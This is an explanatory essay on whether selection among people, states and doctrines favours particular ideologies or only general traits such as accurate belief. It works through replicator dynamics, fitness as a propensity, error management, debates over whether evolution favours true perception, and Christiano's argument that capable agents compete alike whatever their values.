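# Does selection favour particular ideologies, or only general traits such as rationality?

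## What it means for selection to favour an ideology

Selection can act through differences in how many children people have, how long states last, how much firms grow and how many converts doctrines win. These processes fairly clearly favour traits useful to almost anybody, such as patience, accurate beliefs and the ability to cooperate. It is much less clear whether they also determine what people end up wanting. Liberty, piety, equality or conquest may have had an advantage from the start, or the ideologies now common may owe their position to circumstances that could easily have been different.

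*Selection* is a change in the shares of competing variants caused by differences in how well they survive, multiply or gain resources. *Fitness* is the expected rate at which a variant multiplies in a given environment. *Values* are what an agent or group wants for its own sake. If a king wants gold only to build a cathedral, the gold is a means, and what he values is the cathedral, or the divine favour or fame he hopes it will bring. An *ideology* is a shared package of values, norms and beliefs about how people should live and be governed. A *general trait* is a feature that helps its holder under nearly any values and in nearly any environment. Accurate belief is the usual example, since a correct map helps both a crusader and a pacifist.

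An ideology combines many beliefs and rules, so its success need not come from its values. Suppose a sect forbids drinking from a certain river because it considers the river holy, and the river carries cholera. The sect's share of the population grows because of that one rule, and the rest of its doctrine spreads too. Bendor writes in *The Cognitive Complexity of Ideologies and the Ambitious Aspirations of Ideologists* that liberalism, conservatism and socialism are complex symbolic structures that take specialisation to master. Most people never specialise, and reason about politics by sorting others into friends and foes. A count of self-described socialists therefore measures loyalty at least as much as values, and selection could favour the loyalty without favouring the values.

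### The arithmetic of shares

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just the same if this resemblance came from cultural inheritance instead of genes. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can consume still undergo selection as long as one divides faster. An ideology can likewise lose share without being attacked, even while its following grows, if another ideology's following grows faster.

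The replicator equation puts this into symbols, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it in a few steps. Let p be the share of the population that carries some variant, W the fitness of that variant, and W̄ the average fitness of the whole population, with each variant counting in proportion to its share. The variant's share in the next generation is then

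p′ = p · W / W̄

and subtracting p from both sides gives the change from one generation to the next:

p′ − p = p · (W − W̄) / W̄

If the change per generation is small, a continuous rate of change can stand in for the step, and the result is the equation that Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. The course text *Replicator Dynamics* has it in a plainer form, without the divisor:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − φ), where φ = Σ xⱼ fⱼ

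Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ is its fitness and φ is the average fitness. (The divisor only changes the speed, and by the same factor for every variant.) A variant's share grows in proportion to its current share multiplied by its fitness minus the average. Fitness may depend on which other variants are present. For example, the prospects of a peaceful ideology depend on how many raiders are nearby. If a variant's fitness equals the average, its share stays the same. *Neutral selection* is competition in which variants that differ only in their values have equal fitness, and under it the equation predicts no change in how common any values are.

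### Favoured in advance and successful afterwards

An old complaint against Darwinism is that "the survival of the fittest" is empty. If the fittest are by definition whoever survived, the phrase means only "the survival of those that survive", as Pence and Ramsey put it. Biologists have sometimes invited this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation. Claims about ideologies can be empty in the same way. Saying that liberal democracy spread because it was fitter doesn't explain its spread if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread.

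The standard reply, from papers by Robert Brandon (1978) and by Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979), is that fitness is a propensity. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an organism can be disposed to leave many offspring but, through bad luck, leave none. In the simplest version, x is fitter than y in environment E if the probability that x leaves more offspring than y in E is above one half. Particular cases can then contradict the claim that the fitter variant will probably do better, and the claim is explanatory because the disposition depends on features of the organism and its surroundings.

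The average number of offspring is too crude a measure of fitness. In Brandon's example, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but growth multiplies, so every two years the first line grows fourfold and the second threefold. Pence and Ramsey deal with such cases by considering every possible line of descent, weighting each by its probability, and measuring growth over the very long run. By their definition, an organism certain to leave one offspring per generation is fitter than one equally likely to leave none or two, because the second organism's line will almost surely die out.

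The propensity account matters for ideologies because it defines a variant's fitness relative to an environment. This allows two different claims about an ideology. It is *favoured ex ante* if, before knowing which environment and history will occur, one should expect it to gain share. It has *won ex post* if it did gain share.

A small example shows how much these can differ. Ideologies A and B start with equal followings. A fair coin toss decides whether they face environment 1 or environment 2, and the environment then stays fixed. A's following changes by a factor of 1.2 per generation in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. For B, the two factors are swapped.

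| After 20 generations | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following of A, relative to its start | × 38.3 | × 0.12 |
| Following of B, relative to its start | × 0.12 | × 38.3 |
| Ratio of A to B | about 315 to 1 | about 1 to 315 |
| Advantage from a trait worth 5% per generation | × 2.65 | × 2.65 |

In environment 1, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2/0.9, or 4/3, each generation. A's share rises from 50% to 57% after one generation, 81% after five and 99.7% after twenty. An observer at that point would see that A had almost entirely replaced B, and A was much fitter under the conditions that held. But the two ideologies had the same prospects before the toss, so selection favoured neither ex ante.

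(The equal start matters slightly. If A began with 10% of the population, its expected share after twenty generations would be about 49%, simply because a rare variant has more to gain than to lose. B would enjoy the same bonus in A's place. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between them is zero from any starting point, and this is the better measure of whether the set-up leans towards either.)

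If a general trait, say patience, also multiplies its holders' growth by 1.05 in both environments, then over twenty generations patient people increase by a factor of about 2.65 relative to impatient people of the same ideology, whichever way the toss goes. This is much smaller than the factor of 315 between the ideologies, so impatient followers of the winning ideology still outnumber patient followers of the losing one by about 119 to 1. But a forecaster could have predicted at the outset that patience would spread, though not which ideology would win. Selection among ideologies can therefore be strong even when no ideology is favoured in advance.

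The outcome depends heavily on the environment staying fixed. If the two environments alternated, A and B would each grow by a factor of 1.08 every two generations and would be equal after twenty. A third ideology that grew by a steady factor of 1.05 per generation would then beat both, growing by a factor of 2.65 over the twenty generations against their 2.16, for the same reason that the steady organism wins in Brandon's example. In a fixed environment, the steady ideology finishes about 14 to 1 behind whichever rival the toss happened to suit. The longer conditions stay stable, the more the outcome depends on which conditions happened to hold.

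Political psychology has a similar idea to that of ideologies matched to surroundings. *Social Cues and Ideology* tests experimentally whether liberals and conservatives behave differently because they are sensitive to different cues, which would be consistent with two alternative strategies for avoiding social risks. If the ideologies do represent such strategies, nobody can say which one selection favours without specifying the risks.

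### Genes, persons, groups and ideas

A claim about selection must also specify what is multiplying. As Lewens recounts in *Cultural Selection*, Darwin applied natural selection to both words and whole tribes in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He agreed with the linguist Max Müller that shorter and easier forms of words prevail, and he thought that a tribe rich in patriotism, obedience, courage and sympathy would defeat most others.

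An ideology can gain share by several of these routes. Selection on genes changes how common inherited dispositions are, such as deference to elders. Selection on persons depends on who survives and has children. Selection on groups occurs as tribes or states expand, collapse or are conquered, and firms in a market face something similar. *The Roots of Rationality* lists market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution as processes that influence which traits persist in a population. Selection on ideas depends on who copies whom, so a doctrine can spread by persuading strangers even if its believers have no children.

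Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines a replicator as an entity that produces copies of itself, and an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. In Darwin's tribal case, the tribe is the interactor. The replicators are whatever carries courage and sympathy from one generation to the next, which Darwin thought could be instinct or the example of admired people.

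Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out its normal counterpart inside the organism, while organisms left with only the mutant form die. The two pressures balance and the mixture persists. Similarly, an idea could spread easily from mind to mind but ruin any group in which everybody holds it. Selection would then favour the idea among minds but not among groups. Lewontin also complained that theorising about selection above and below the individual had far outrun direct observation, a concern that bears on attempts to explain the rise of an ideology by competition between societies.

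What people value can change without selection. Lewens notes that Darwin does not use selection to explain how moral rules improved after the tribal stage. Darwin appeals instead to language, experience and reasoning, by which people come to see that sympathy for their own nation should extend to all nations. When people each reason their way to the same conclusion, the distribution of opinion changes without one doctrine out-multiplying another.

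Selection also differs from drift, the change in shares that comes from chance in a finite population, though the two are hard to tell apart from outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness gives an example in which past counts put the fitness of two populations in the ratio 7 to 3, but the next generation comes out even. Chance may have intervened, or the estimate of 7 to 3 may have been wrong. At least in principle, one can find out which by examining the traits themselves and how well they meet the problems the environment poses. More past counts would not settle the question, since drift might have produced them too.

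The difficulty is worse for ideologies because there are few rival states and world religions, and drift is strongest in small populations. So anyone who claims that an ideology was fitter needs to point to a mechanism, such as cheaper credit or larger armies, that they could identify without knowing who won.

### Three possible answers

Selection might determine which values societies hold. Under enough competitive pressure, societies would then converge on the same ends from almost any starting point, much as unrelated populations may converge on the same true beliefs about predators. Or selection might be neutral between values, because capable agents pursue much the same means whatever their ends. The mix of values would then change only through drift, accident and argument. Or selection might remove only the values that ruin their holders, and historical accident would determine which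 of the remaining values prevails.

A game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolutionary game theory shows how selection could eliminate some strategies without favouring any one of those that remain. Two of the game's four strategies earn a payoff of 1 and the other two earn ½, whichever strategy they meet. Any mixture of the two better strategies drives out the two worse ones, but the proportion between the better two changes by drift because their payoffs are equal.

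The two-environment example can produce a similar pattern without any neutrality. If we add another ideology that multiplies by 0.8 in both environments, it trails the winner by about 3,300 to 1 after twenty generations, whichever environment the coin toss selects. We could therefore predict that this ideology would fail but not whether A or B would win, even though selection between A and B was strong.

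How strongly selection favours particular ideologies depends on how narrow a range of them it allows. Selection fixes the content of values if the range contains only one ideology, but is close to neutral if the range excludes only suicidal cults. Convergence among societies with unrelated origins would suggest a narrow range, while very different goals among equally successful societies would suggest a wide one.

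In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld raises the same issue on a larger scale. He argues that people have reason to take account of what intelligent beings in distant parts of the universe value, which requires estimating those values. He suggests starting from human moral attitudes and examining whether biological and cultural evolution systematically favour them. Attitudes would be common in other civilisations if they are necessary and rare if they are coincidental. This is the question of what selection favours ex ante, with other civilisations in place of repeated coin tosses.

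Oesterheld warns against just-so stories about why human practices must be universal. He also warns that path dependence, where an outcome depends on starting conditions and early accidents, could make a group of humans unrepresentative even of civilisations very like our own. Still, he guesses that beings elsewhere will care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, though many may care about preserving local traditions. He also guesses that many probably care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate. Some of these guesses describe values more generally than others. Attachment to one particular scripture looks like an accident of one planet's history, while attachment to inherited custom might arise wherever creatures learn from their elders, so whether selection favours "traditionalism" could depend on which of the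 two the word refers to.

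## How selection shapes factual beliefs

Selection could spread an attachment to inherited custom while the elders of each place supplied the customs themselves. Factual beliefs form in much the same way. A French child learns from their surroundings that Paris is the capital of France, using eyes, memory and a readiness to believe what adults say, all of which selection produced. If the government had moved to Lyon a century ago, a child with the same genes would now believe that Lyon is the capital.

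Selection can favour a faculty that forms beliefs from evidence, which is a general trait, or a particular belief that its holder acquires almost regardless of evidence. Most of what people believe comes from such faculties, yet people who have never met, and whose ancestors lived on different continents, agree that fire burns and that stones sink. A general trait can therefore make people agree about particular matters on which selection never acted directly. Anyone who expects capable people to converge on the same values may have a similar process in mind. It is easier to see how that process works, and when it fails, in the case of facts.

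### Useful beliefs and true beliefs

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, gave the classic reason to expect selection to produce true beliefs. He wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before reproducing. An induction is a step from past cases to new ones, and Quine thought it depended on a sense of which things resemble each other. If colour goes with poison, a bird that sorts berries by colour can learn which ones are poisonous, while a bird that sorts them by the side of the bush they grew on would learn nothing. Quine attributes our inborn sense of similarity to natural selection insofar as it fits the regularities of nature (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He adds that people revise this sense as they mature, and that science moves it further from its animal origins.

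*Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* sets out a common argument that evolution must have made us rational. According to this argument, true beliefs help survival more than false ones, so reliable ways of forming beliefs help more than unreliable ones. Reliable ways are rational, so since we evolved, we must be rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked this reasoning, most fully in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), arguing that selection rewards useful beliefs, which need not be true. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had falsely believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and survived.

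The flight example alone does little to weaken Quine's claim, because no faculty could err only in such cases. A mind that gave its owner wrong departure times only for doomed flights would have to know which flights were doomed. Selection acts on faculties over many uses, so Stich needs examples of errors that regularly help people survive or reproduce. The philosopher Nanay defends a more limited claim than Quine's, that selection favours reliable mechanisms for the representations that guide action. This leaves room for error in beliefs on which nobody acts.

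### When one mistake costs more than the other

Selection can favour frequent errors when one kind of error does much more harm than another. Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, while staying put loses the animal 100 units if a predator made the sound. Staying therefore loses more on average whenever the probability of a predator is above 1%. If the probability is 2%, an animal that always flees will run needlessly 98 times in 100, but it will use only 100 units over those 100 rustles, while an animal that always stays will lose 200 on average.

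Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, call this *error management* and derive a general rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Let s be the presence of a snake and e the evidence. If we measure the cost of each mistake against getting the answer right, it pays to treat an object as a snake when

p(e | s) / p(e | not s) > [p(not s) / p(s)] · [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

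In their example, sticks outnumber snakes nine to one and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. If missing a snake also does 1 unit of harm, the animal should jump only when the evidence is at least nine times more likely to come from a snake than from a stick. If a miss does 50 units of harm, the threshold falls to 9/50, so the animal should jump even when the evidence is over five times more likely to come from a stick. Because snakes are also scarcer than sticks, the odds at that threshold are 50 to 1 that it is jumping at a stick.

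Haselton and Nettle apply the rule to a range of known biases. In John Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be faster and nearer than matched sounds that grew quieter. A sound that grows louder usually means that something is approaching, and getting ready too early does less harm than getting ready too late. The experiments are better evidence that the bias exists than that it evolved, since children could also learn it from dodging too late and getting hit.

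Selection acts on an animal's jump away from a possible snake, and two different minds can produce the same jump. One animal jumps because it believes, on very weak evidence, that it sees a snake. Another jumps because it correctly believes that the chance of a snake is 2% and knows how bad a bite would be. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so their theory covers both. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, discuss the problem this creates for an observer. If an animal occasionally enters some neural state when there is no snake, the state might mean "snake" and sometimes be false, or it might mean something weaker and always be true.

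An animal that estimates risk accurately and one that believes a predator is present whenever the risk exceeds 1% act differently when the stakes change. Suppose the animal from the first example is eating a carcass, so that fleeing now means a loss of 10. At a risk of 3%, staying means an average loss of 3. The accurate animal stays and keeps its meal, while the biased one runs and loses 10. Now suppose the animal's young are nearby and missing a predator means a loss of 1,000. At a risk of 0.5%, staying means an average loss of 5 and fleeing a loss of 1. The accurate animal flees, but the biased one believes there is no predator and stays. A biased belief contains a fixed assumption about these losses and works only while that assumption holds. The losses do change in nature. Johnson and colleagues (2013) note that organisms should avoid risky decisions when food is plentiful and dangers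 are few, but that this changes when starvation threatens.

The same weakness affects a much-discussed example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which came up in a 2019 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. A prey animal perceives a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. But if the animal uses the same sense of distance to leap across a 30-foot gap, it falls in. In a paper on better-safe-than-sorry cases, "When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?" (2001), Christopher Stephens concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in many circumstances, but not all. A contributor to the blog discussion cited work by Adrienne Prettyman on real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

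In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for false beliefs that selection has favoured for their own sake. They excluded delusions that come from a breakdown of the belief-forming system, cautious policies of action that commit their holder to no belief at all, and false beliefs that are by-products of a system that is useful overall. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, in which people overrate themselves and their prospects, met these criteria. Such a belief might help by keeping a person trying or by convincing others.

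Some commentators thought McKay and Dennett's view too strict. As the pair report in their reply, *Evolving beliefs*, Haselton and Buss and also Johnson argued that a genuine false belief may produce useful behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy does. It could do so by saving time, since an animal that is sure it has seen a snake doesn't stop to estimate the odds. The dispute is about how often selection builds caution into the belief itself. Both sides can accept that this caution becomes a handicap when the same belief has to guide other decisions.

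### Simulations in which truth loses

Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go much further, arguing that selection tends to drive accurate perception to extinction. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where an icon helps the user manage a file even though the file has neither the icon's colour nor its position.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with a family of games. In the simplest, each of three territories holds between 1 and 100 units of food, and two players take turns to choose one. A "truth" player sees the exact amounts. A "simple" player sees only green for territories whose food exceeds some threshold and red for the rest. Because seeing more takes more time and energy, the simple player chooses first and the game subtracts a set amount from the truth player's payoff. For some amounts, truth players die out.

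Their formulas also explain why. With the best threshold, which is 100/√3 or about 58 units, a simple player who chooses first gets about 69.7 units on average. A player who sees everything and chooses first would get about 75.5, and one who chooses at random would get 50.5. The simple player therefore gets more than three quarters of the gain from perfect sight over choosing at random, so perfect sight is not worthwhile if even a modest number of units is deducted for it. The simple player is not deceived, though, because green territories do hold more food than red ones. This part of the result depends mainly on the deduction for seeing more detail and has little to do with truth as such.

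A more serious challenge comes from goods that are best in moderate amounts. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate it with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog has only a few percepts, it does best to use them to represent how suitable a pool is, so a pool that is far too salty looks the same as one that is far too fresh. Hoffman's group called such a strategy an interface, and in their simulations interfaces drove out strategies that preserved the real order of the pools by saltiness.

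The size of the difference depended partly on how the contest was set up in the simulations. A critique published by the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, points out that in one simulation the accurate organism could not detect differences within the range where its payoffs varied most. Moving its categories by half a category's width would probably have made it much more successful.

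Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, used a theorem instead of simulation. Two players receive the same ambiguous signal about each option. The truth player works out the most probable state of the world and considers only the payoff of that state. The fitness player weights the payoff of every possible state by its probability and takes the option with the highest average. Suppose a cave has a 60% chance of being empty, in which case entering has a payoff of 5, and a 40% chance of containing a bear, in which case entering has a payoff of −100. The truth player concludes that the cave is empty and enters, while the fitness player stays out because the average payoff of entering is −37.

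The fitness player has the better method, but its calculation uses the 60% and the 40%, which are accurate beliefs about the cave. It resembles the animal that jumps because it correctly puts the chance of a snake at 2%. The truth player does worse in the theorem because it discards its own uncertainty before it acts. Hoffman's side could reply that selection might connect the signal directly to the average payoff, so that the player needn't represent any probabilities. That reply is fair as long as the payoffs stay the same.

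*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that enumerates every way of perceiving a world with four equally likely states, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose the states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left digit. A perceiver that only separates the first two states from the last two retains one bit of information and is always right. A perceiver that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two retains 1.5 bits on average and is right 75% of the time. Which distinctions a perceiver keeps therefore matters more than how many it keeps. But if it keeps all its distinctions and adds new ones without using extra resources, its best achievable score never falls. Accurate perception can be a disadvantage when distinctions take a lot of resources, when the perceiver can keep only a few, or when, as in the cave, it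 uses them badly.

### What changes with many goals

Berke and colleagues asked what happens when the frog also has to eat. Suppose that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog that cannot tell fresh pools from very salty ones would still lay its eggs in suitable pools, but it would starve. Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered in 2012 that an organism might have several goals, but they saw no principled reason why having more goals should make perception more accurate.

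Berke and colleagues kept the framework of the earlier simulations. A resource has 11 levels, and each of 1,000 agents sees every level as either red or green according to a fixed rule. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faces between 2 and 11 options, knows the current payoff of each level, and picks from the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colour assignments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching in an offspring. The simulation varies the number of payoff functions, which represent different tasks. A rule counts as accurate if one colour covers all the levels below some point and the other covers all the levels above it.

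| Number of different tasks | Simulations in which an accurate rule became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one task, the earlier result returns, and even the 8% of cases in which accurate rules won were mostly luck, because the best levels happened to lie near one end. Accuracy rises with the number of tasks, although about 99% of the random starting rules were inaccurate. Accurate rules can win without thousands of tasks if the tasks differ enough. When Berke and colleagues used two tasks whose payoff functions overlapped by about half, accurate rules won in 91% of simulations, and they won in all of them when the overlap was about a tenth.

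Most of the winning agents were accurate only in a coarse sense. They split the scale near the middle and could not tell level 7 from level 11. The result also depends on the perceptual rule staying the same while the goals change. A frog that saw pools one way when it was hungry and another way when it was ready to lay could have a separate interface for each purpose. Berke and colleagues think human vision does not work like that. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, which suggests that knowledge and goals have little influence on how things look. They concede that this view of vision is controversial, and that an animal with very few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, might get by with an interface.

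Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint, supplies a proof where Berke and colleagues had simulations. For two states of the world w₁ and w₂, let f(w) be the value of state w for a given task, and define

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²

An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to give the same estimate for both, which causes a loss proportional to σ². Suppose a very salty pool and a very fresh one are both worth 0 to a frog for laying eggs, but are worth 0 and 10 for food. If the frog only lays eggs, σ² is 0 and confusing the pools does no harm. If it lays and eats equally often, σ² is 50 and confusing them is harmful. In Dalla Riva's model, selection therefore preserves the distinctions that the agent's tasks require and does not protect the rest. The model yields Hoffman's result when there is one task and Berke's when there are many varied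 tasks. If the agent lacks the capacity for every useful distinction, those that matter most often or most heavily get priority.

Dalla Riva also recounts an objection that Anderson raised against Hoffman in 2015. Animals have to keep salt, water and temperature within limits, and an animal whose percept means only "bad" cannot tell whether it needs more salt or less. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, model a changing environment, where picking up apparently useless information about one's surroundings raises fitness, up to a point, even in competition with an organism that uses the same number of bits. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly treats spatial vision as a case in which fitness requires an accurate model of the world.

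### When flexibility repays its cost

All this favours faculties that respond to evidence, but they require tissue, energy and time, and an organism makes mistakes while it learns. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the benefits of flexibility outweigh these drawbacks when the conditions that matter to the organism vary but the relation between those conditions and the cues it can observe stays reasonably constant.

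The predator example can illustrate his point. Fleeing still means a loss of 1, and staying near a predator means a loss of 100. A flexible animal flees only when it detects a certain smell, which accompanies 95% of predators and 10% of harmless rustles. The table gives the average loss per rustle, excluding any loss from having a nose.

| Share of rustles that come from predators | Always flee | Never flee | Flee at the smell |
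|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 50 | 3.0 |

Following the smell is best only in the middle row. Where predators are very rare, the animal should ignore the smell, because the risk stays below 1% even when the smell is present. Where half of all rustles come from predators, it should run even when there is no smell, because the risk is still about 5%. In both cases the smell is too weak as evidence to change the best action, so being able to detect it doesn't help. Following the smell is better than always running or never running when between about 0.1% and 15% of rustles come from predators. If the nose uses up half a unit per rustle, that range shrinks to between about 0.6% and 7%.

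The flexible animal is often wrong even where it does best. In the middle row it misses only one predator in twenty, but more than nine in ten of its flights happen when there is no predator. Godfrey-Smith, followed by Nanay, distinguishes two senses in which an alarm can be reliable. It may seldom fail to sound when there is danger, or seldom sound when there is none. Selection can favour the animal's alarm even though it is reliable only in the first sense.

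*The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models fitness as depending on both an organism's rate of perceptual error and the resources it needs to achieve that rate. As organisms become more efficient at processing information, they can make finer distinctions. But if the environment becomes more complex faster than processing becomes more efficient, the model predicts that organisms will stall at the boundary between high-fidelity and low-fidelity perception. A general ability to form accurate beliefs therefore has limits even where accuracy is useful.

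We would expect selection to supply the content itself in the top and bottom rows of the table, where a fixed response wins. Snakes are the standard example of a danger that stays the same for thousands of generations and leaves little chance to learn from one's own mistakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-reared monkeys films edited so that another monkey appeared terrified of toy snakes or of flowers. The viewers learned to fear the toy snakes but not the flowers. So the monkeys inherited a readiness to believe, on very little evidence, that snakes are dangerous, rather than the belief itself. In a monkey troop, this readiness has nearly the same effect as inheriting the belief.

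Some expectations about objects seem to need even less experience. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that appeared to rotate straight through a hidden box. The infants looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped where the box should have been, as if they expected the box to still be there. They had had five months in which to learn, so the experiment cannot prove that the expectation is inborn. But if selection fixed any belief, it would probably be one of this kind, because solid objects behave alike in every habitat and animals need to know how they behave for nearly everything they do.

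### What makes factual beliefs converge

Maya and Babylonian astronomers had no contact, yet both knew that Venus completes five of its cycles in eight years. Having the same faculties and watching the same planet for generations was enough for them to agree about the cycle, but they still associated Venus with different gods.

The agreement depended first on a *common target*, a planet whose cycle was the same whoever observed it. Two children from different countries who each learn the name of their own capital use their faculties equally well but form different beliefs, because they are learning about different cities. Reliable faculties lead people to agree only on questions that have the same answer for all of them. Even then, people may draw different distinctions. Dalla Riva's argument implies that herders and fishermen should notice different things about the weather if their work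 depends on different things. But if both have a view about whether it will rain tomorrow, the same weather will determine whether they are right.

*Feedback from error* is also needed. An astronomer who wrongly predicts that Venus will reappear next week soon finds out, but someone who is wrong about the planet's god gets no such correction. Noise can also hide errors. European physicians bled their patients for centuries, and since many patients recover and others die whatever the doctor does, no single case showed that the treatment was harmful. Communication makes the problem larger. A false belief about a distant country can pass through thousands of people without harming any of them. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, points out that people acquire most of their beliefs, including most of their misbeliefs, from others, and he thinks that few if any of these misbeliefs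 are adaptations.

The remaining condition is that stakes vary across decisions. Two peoples might live among the same leopards, one in open country where fleeing is easy and one on cliffs where it is dangerous. If their only decision were whether to run, each could indefinitely hold a different distorted belief about how common leopards are, because fleeing is more dangerous for one than for the other. But suppose both must also decide where to graze animals, when to travel at night and how many guards to post. Only an accurate estimate suits all these decisions, and since the leopards are the same, the two peoples' estimates should converge.

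The factual claims within an ideology meet these conditions unevenly. A doctrine about how to grow more grain has a common target, and every harvest tests it, though rulers can suppress the results for a time. No one living can observe whether a doctrine about the afterlife is true. Rival ideologies would therefore be expected to converge on agriculture long before they converge on theology. Values raise a further difficulty because it is disputed whether they have any target to track.

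## The argument that selection is neutral between goals

Even if there are no facts about which values are correct, selection could still favour some values because of their effects. A people that wants large families, for example, will probably outgrow one that wants quiet. But this can happen only if different values lead to different behaviour. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), a post on his blog Rational Altruist, Paul Christiano argued that sufficiently capable agents would mostly behave alike whatever their values. He wrote it partly to counter the fear that competition will eventually remove all empathy and leave only self-interest.

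Christiano imagines one party that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first party started making people happy at once, the second would expand unchecked. The first would do better to gather resources just as eagerly, or to join others in stopping the expansion, and make people happy later. The two would therefore behave alike while the competition lasted, and selection would favour neither.

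### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that almost any goal about the future gives its holder a reason to survive and gather resources. Someone who wants a cathedral to stand in 500 years and someone who wants a forest there instead both need land, money and protection from enemies. These are *instrumental goals*, which are wanted as means to another goal. The claim covers only goals about the future, because a person who cares only about tonight's dinner has no reason to save. Christiano accepts this exception and expects selection to favour patience.

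Agents must also be capable enough to notice such reasons and act on them. Christiano has in mind agents that start with a desired outcome and work backwards to the steps that lead to it. He calls them consequentialist, which here refers to how they plan, not to their ethics.

The agents must also be able to pass on their values intact. An heir who prefers forests will not finish the cathedral, however well the founder invested. Christiano notes that even people who value diversity or freedom of choice have reason to want descendants who share those values, if the diversity is to last beyond one generation.

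Finally, agents must be able to delay spending resources on what they value. If the cathedral builders can put off building until the competition is over, wanting cathedrals doesn't slow them down. When all four premises hold, agents with different goals survive and grow equally well, so selection is neutral between their goals.

### Two funds that grow at 5%

Suppose the cathedral builders have a fund of 60 million and the forest lovers have one of 40 million, and both reinvest everything at 5% a year. After a century, each fund is about 131 times as large, and the shares are still 60% and 40%. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) models Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which gives the same result.

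The result changes if the forest lovers spend something along the way.

| What the forest lovers spend | Their share after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| 1% of the fund, once, at the start | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 1% of the fund every year | 19.6% | 0.4% |

Spending on their values once lowers agents' share slightly and does no further harm, but spending the same amount regularly nearly eliminates them because the loss compounds. The premise that spending can wait is therefore quite demanding. It allows agents to spend something on their values before the competition ends, but only rarely or in amounts so small that they hardly add up.

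Carl Shulman described a case in which they would be that small. Two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who have rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that copy themselves wherever they land. The Eudaimonian probes also carry an instruction to start creating happy people once there is nothing left to settle. A probe needs vast stores of astronomical and technical data anyway, and Shulman supposes that the instruction adds perhaps a billionth to them. Since the data are only part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days after the Locusts.

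The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so only those within a few billion light-years are available, and over that distance this handicap stays too small to notice. Without that limit, it would eventually matter. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the gap would grow to a trillion light-years, and the Locusts could surround their rivals and take nearly everything beyond.

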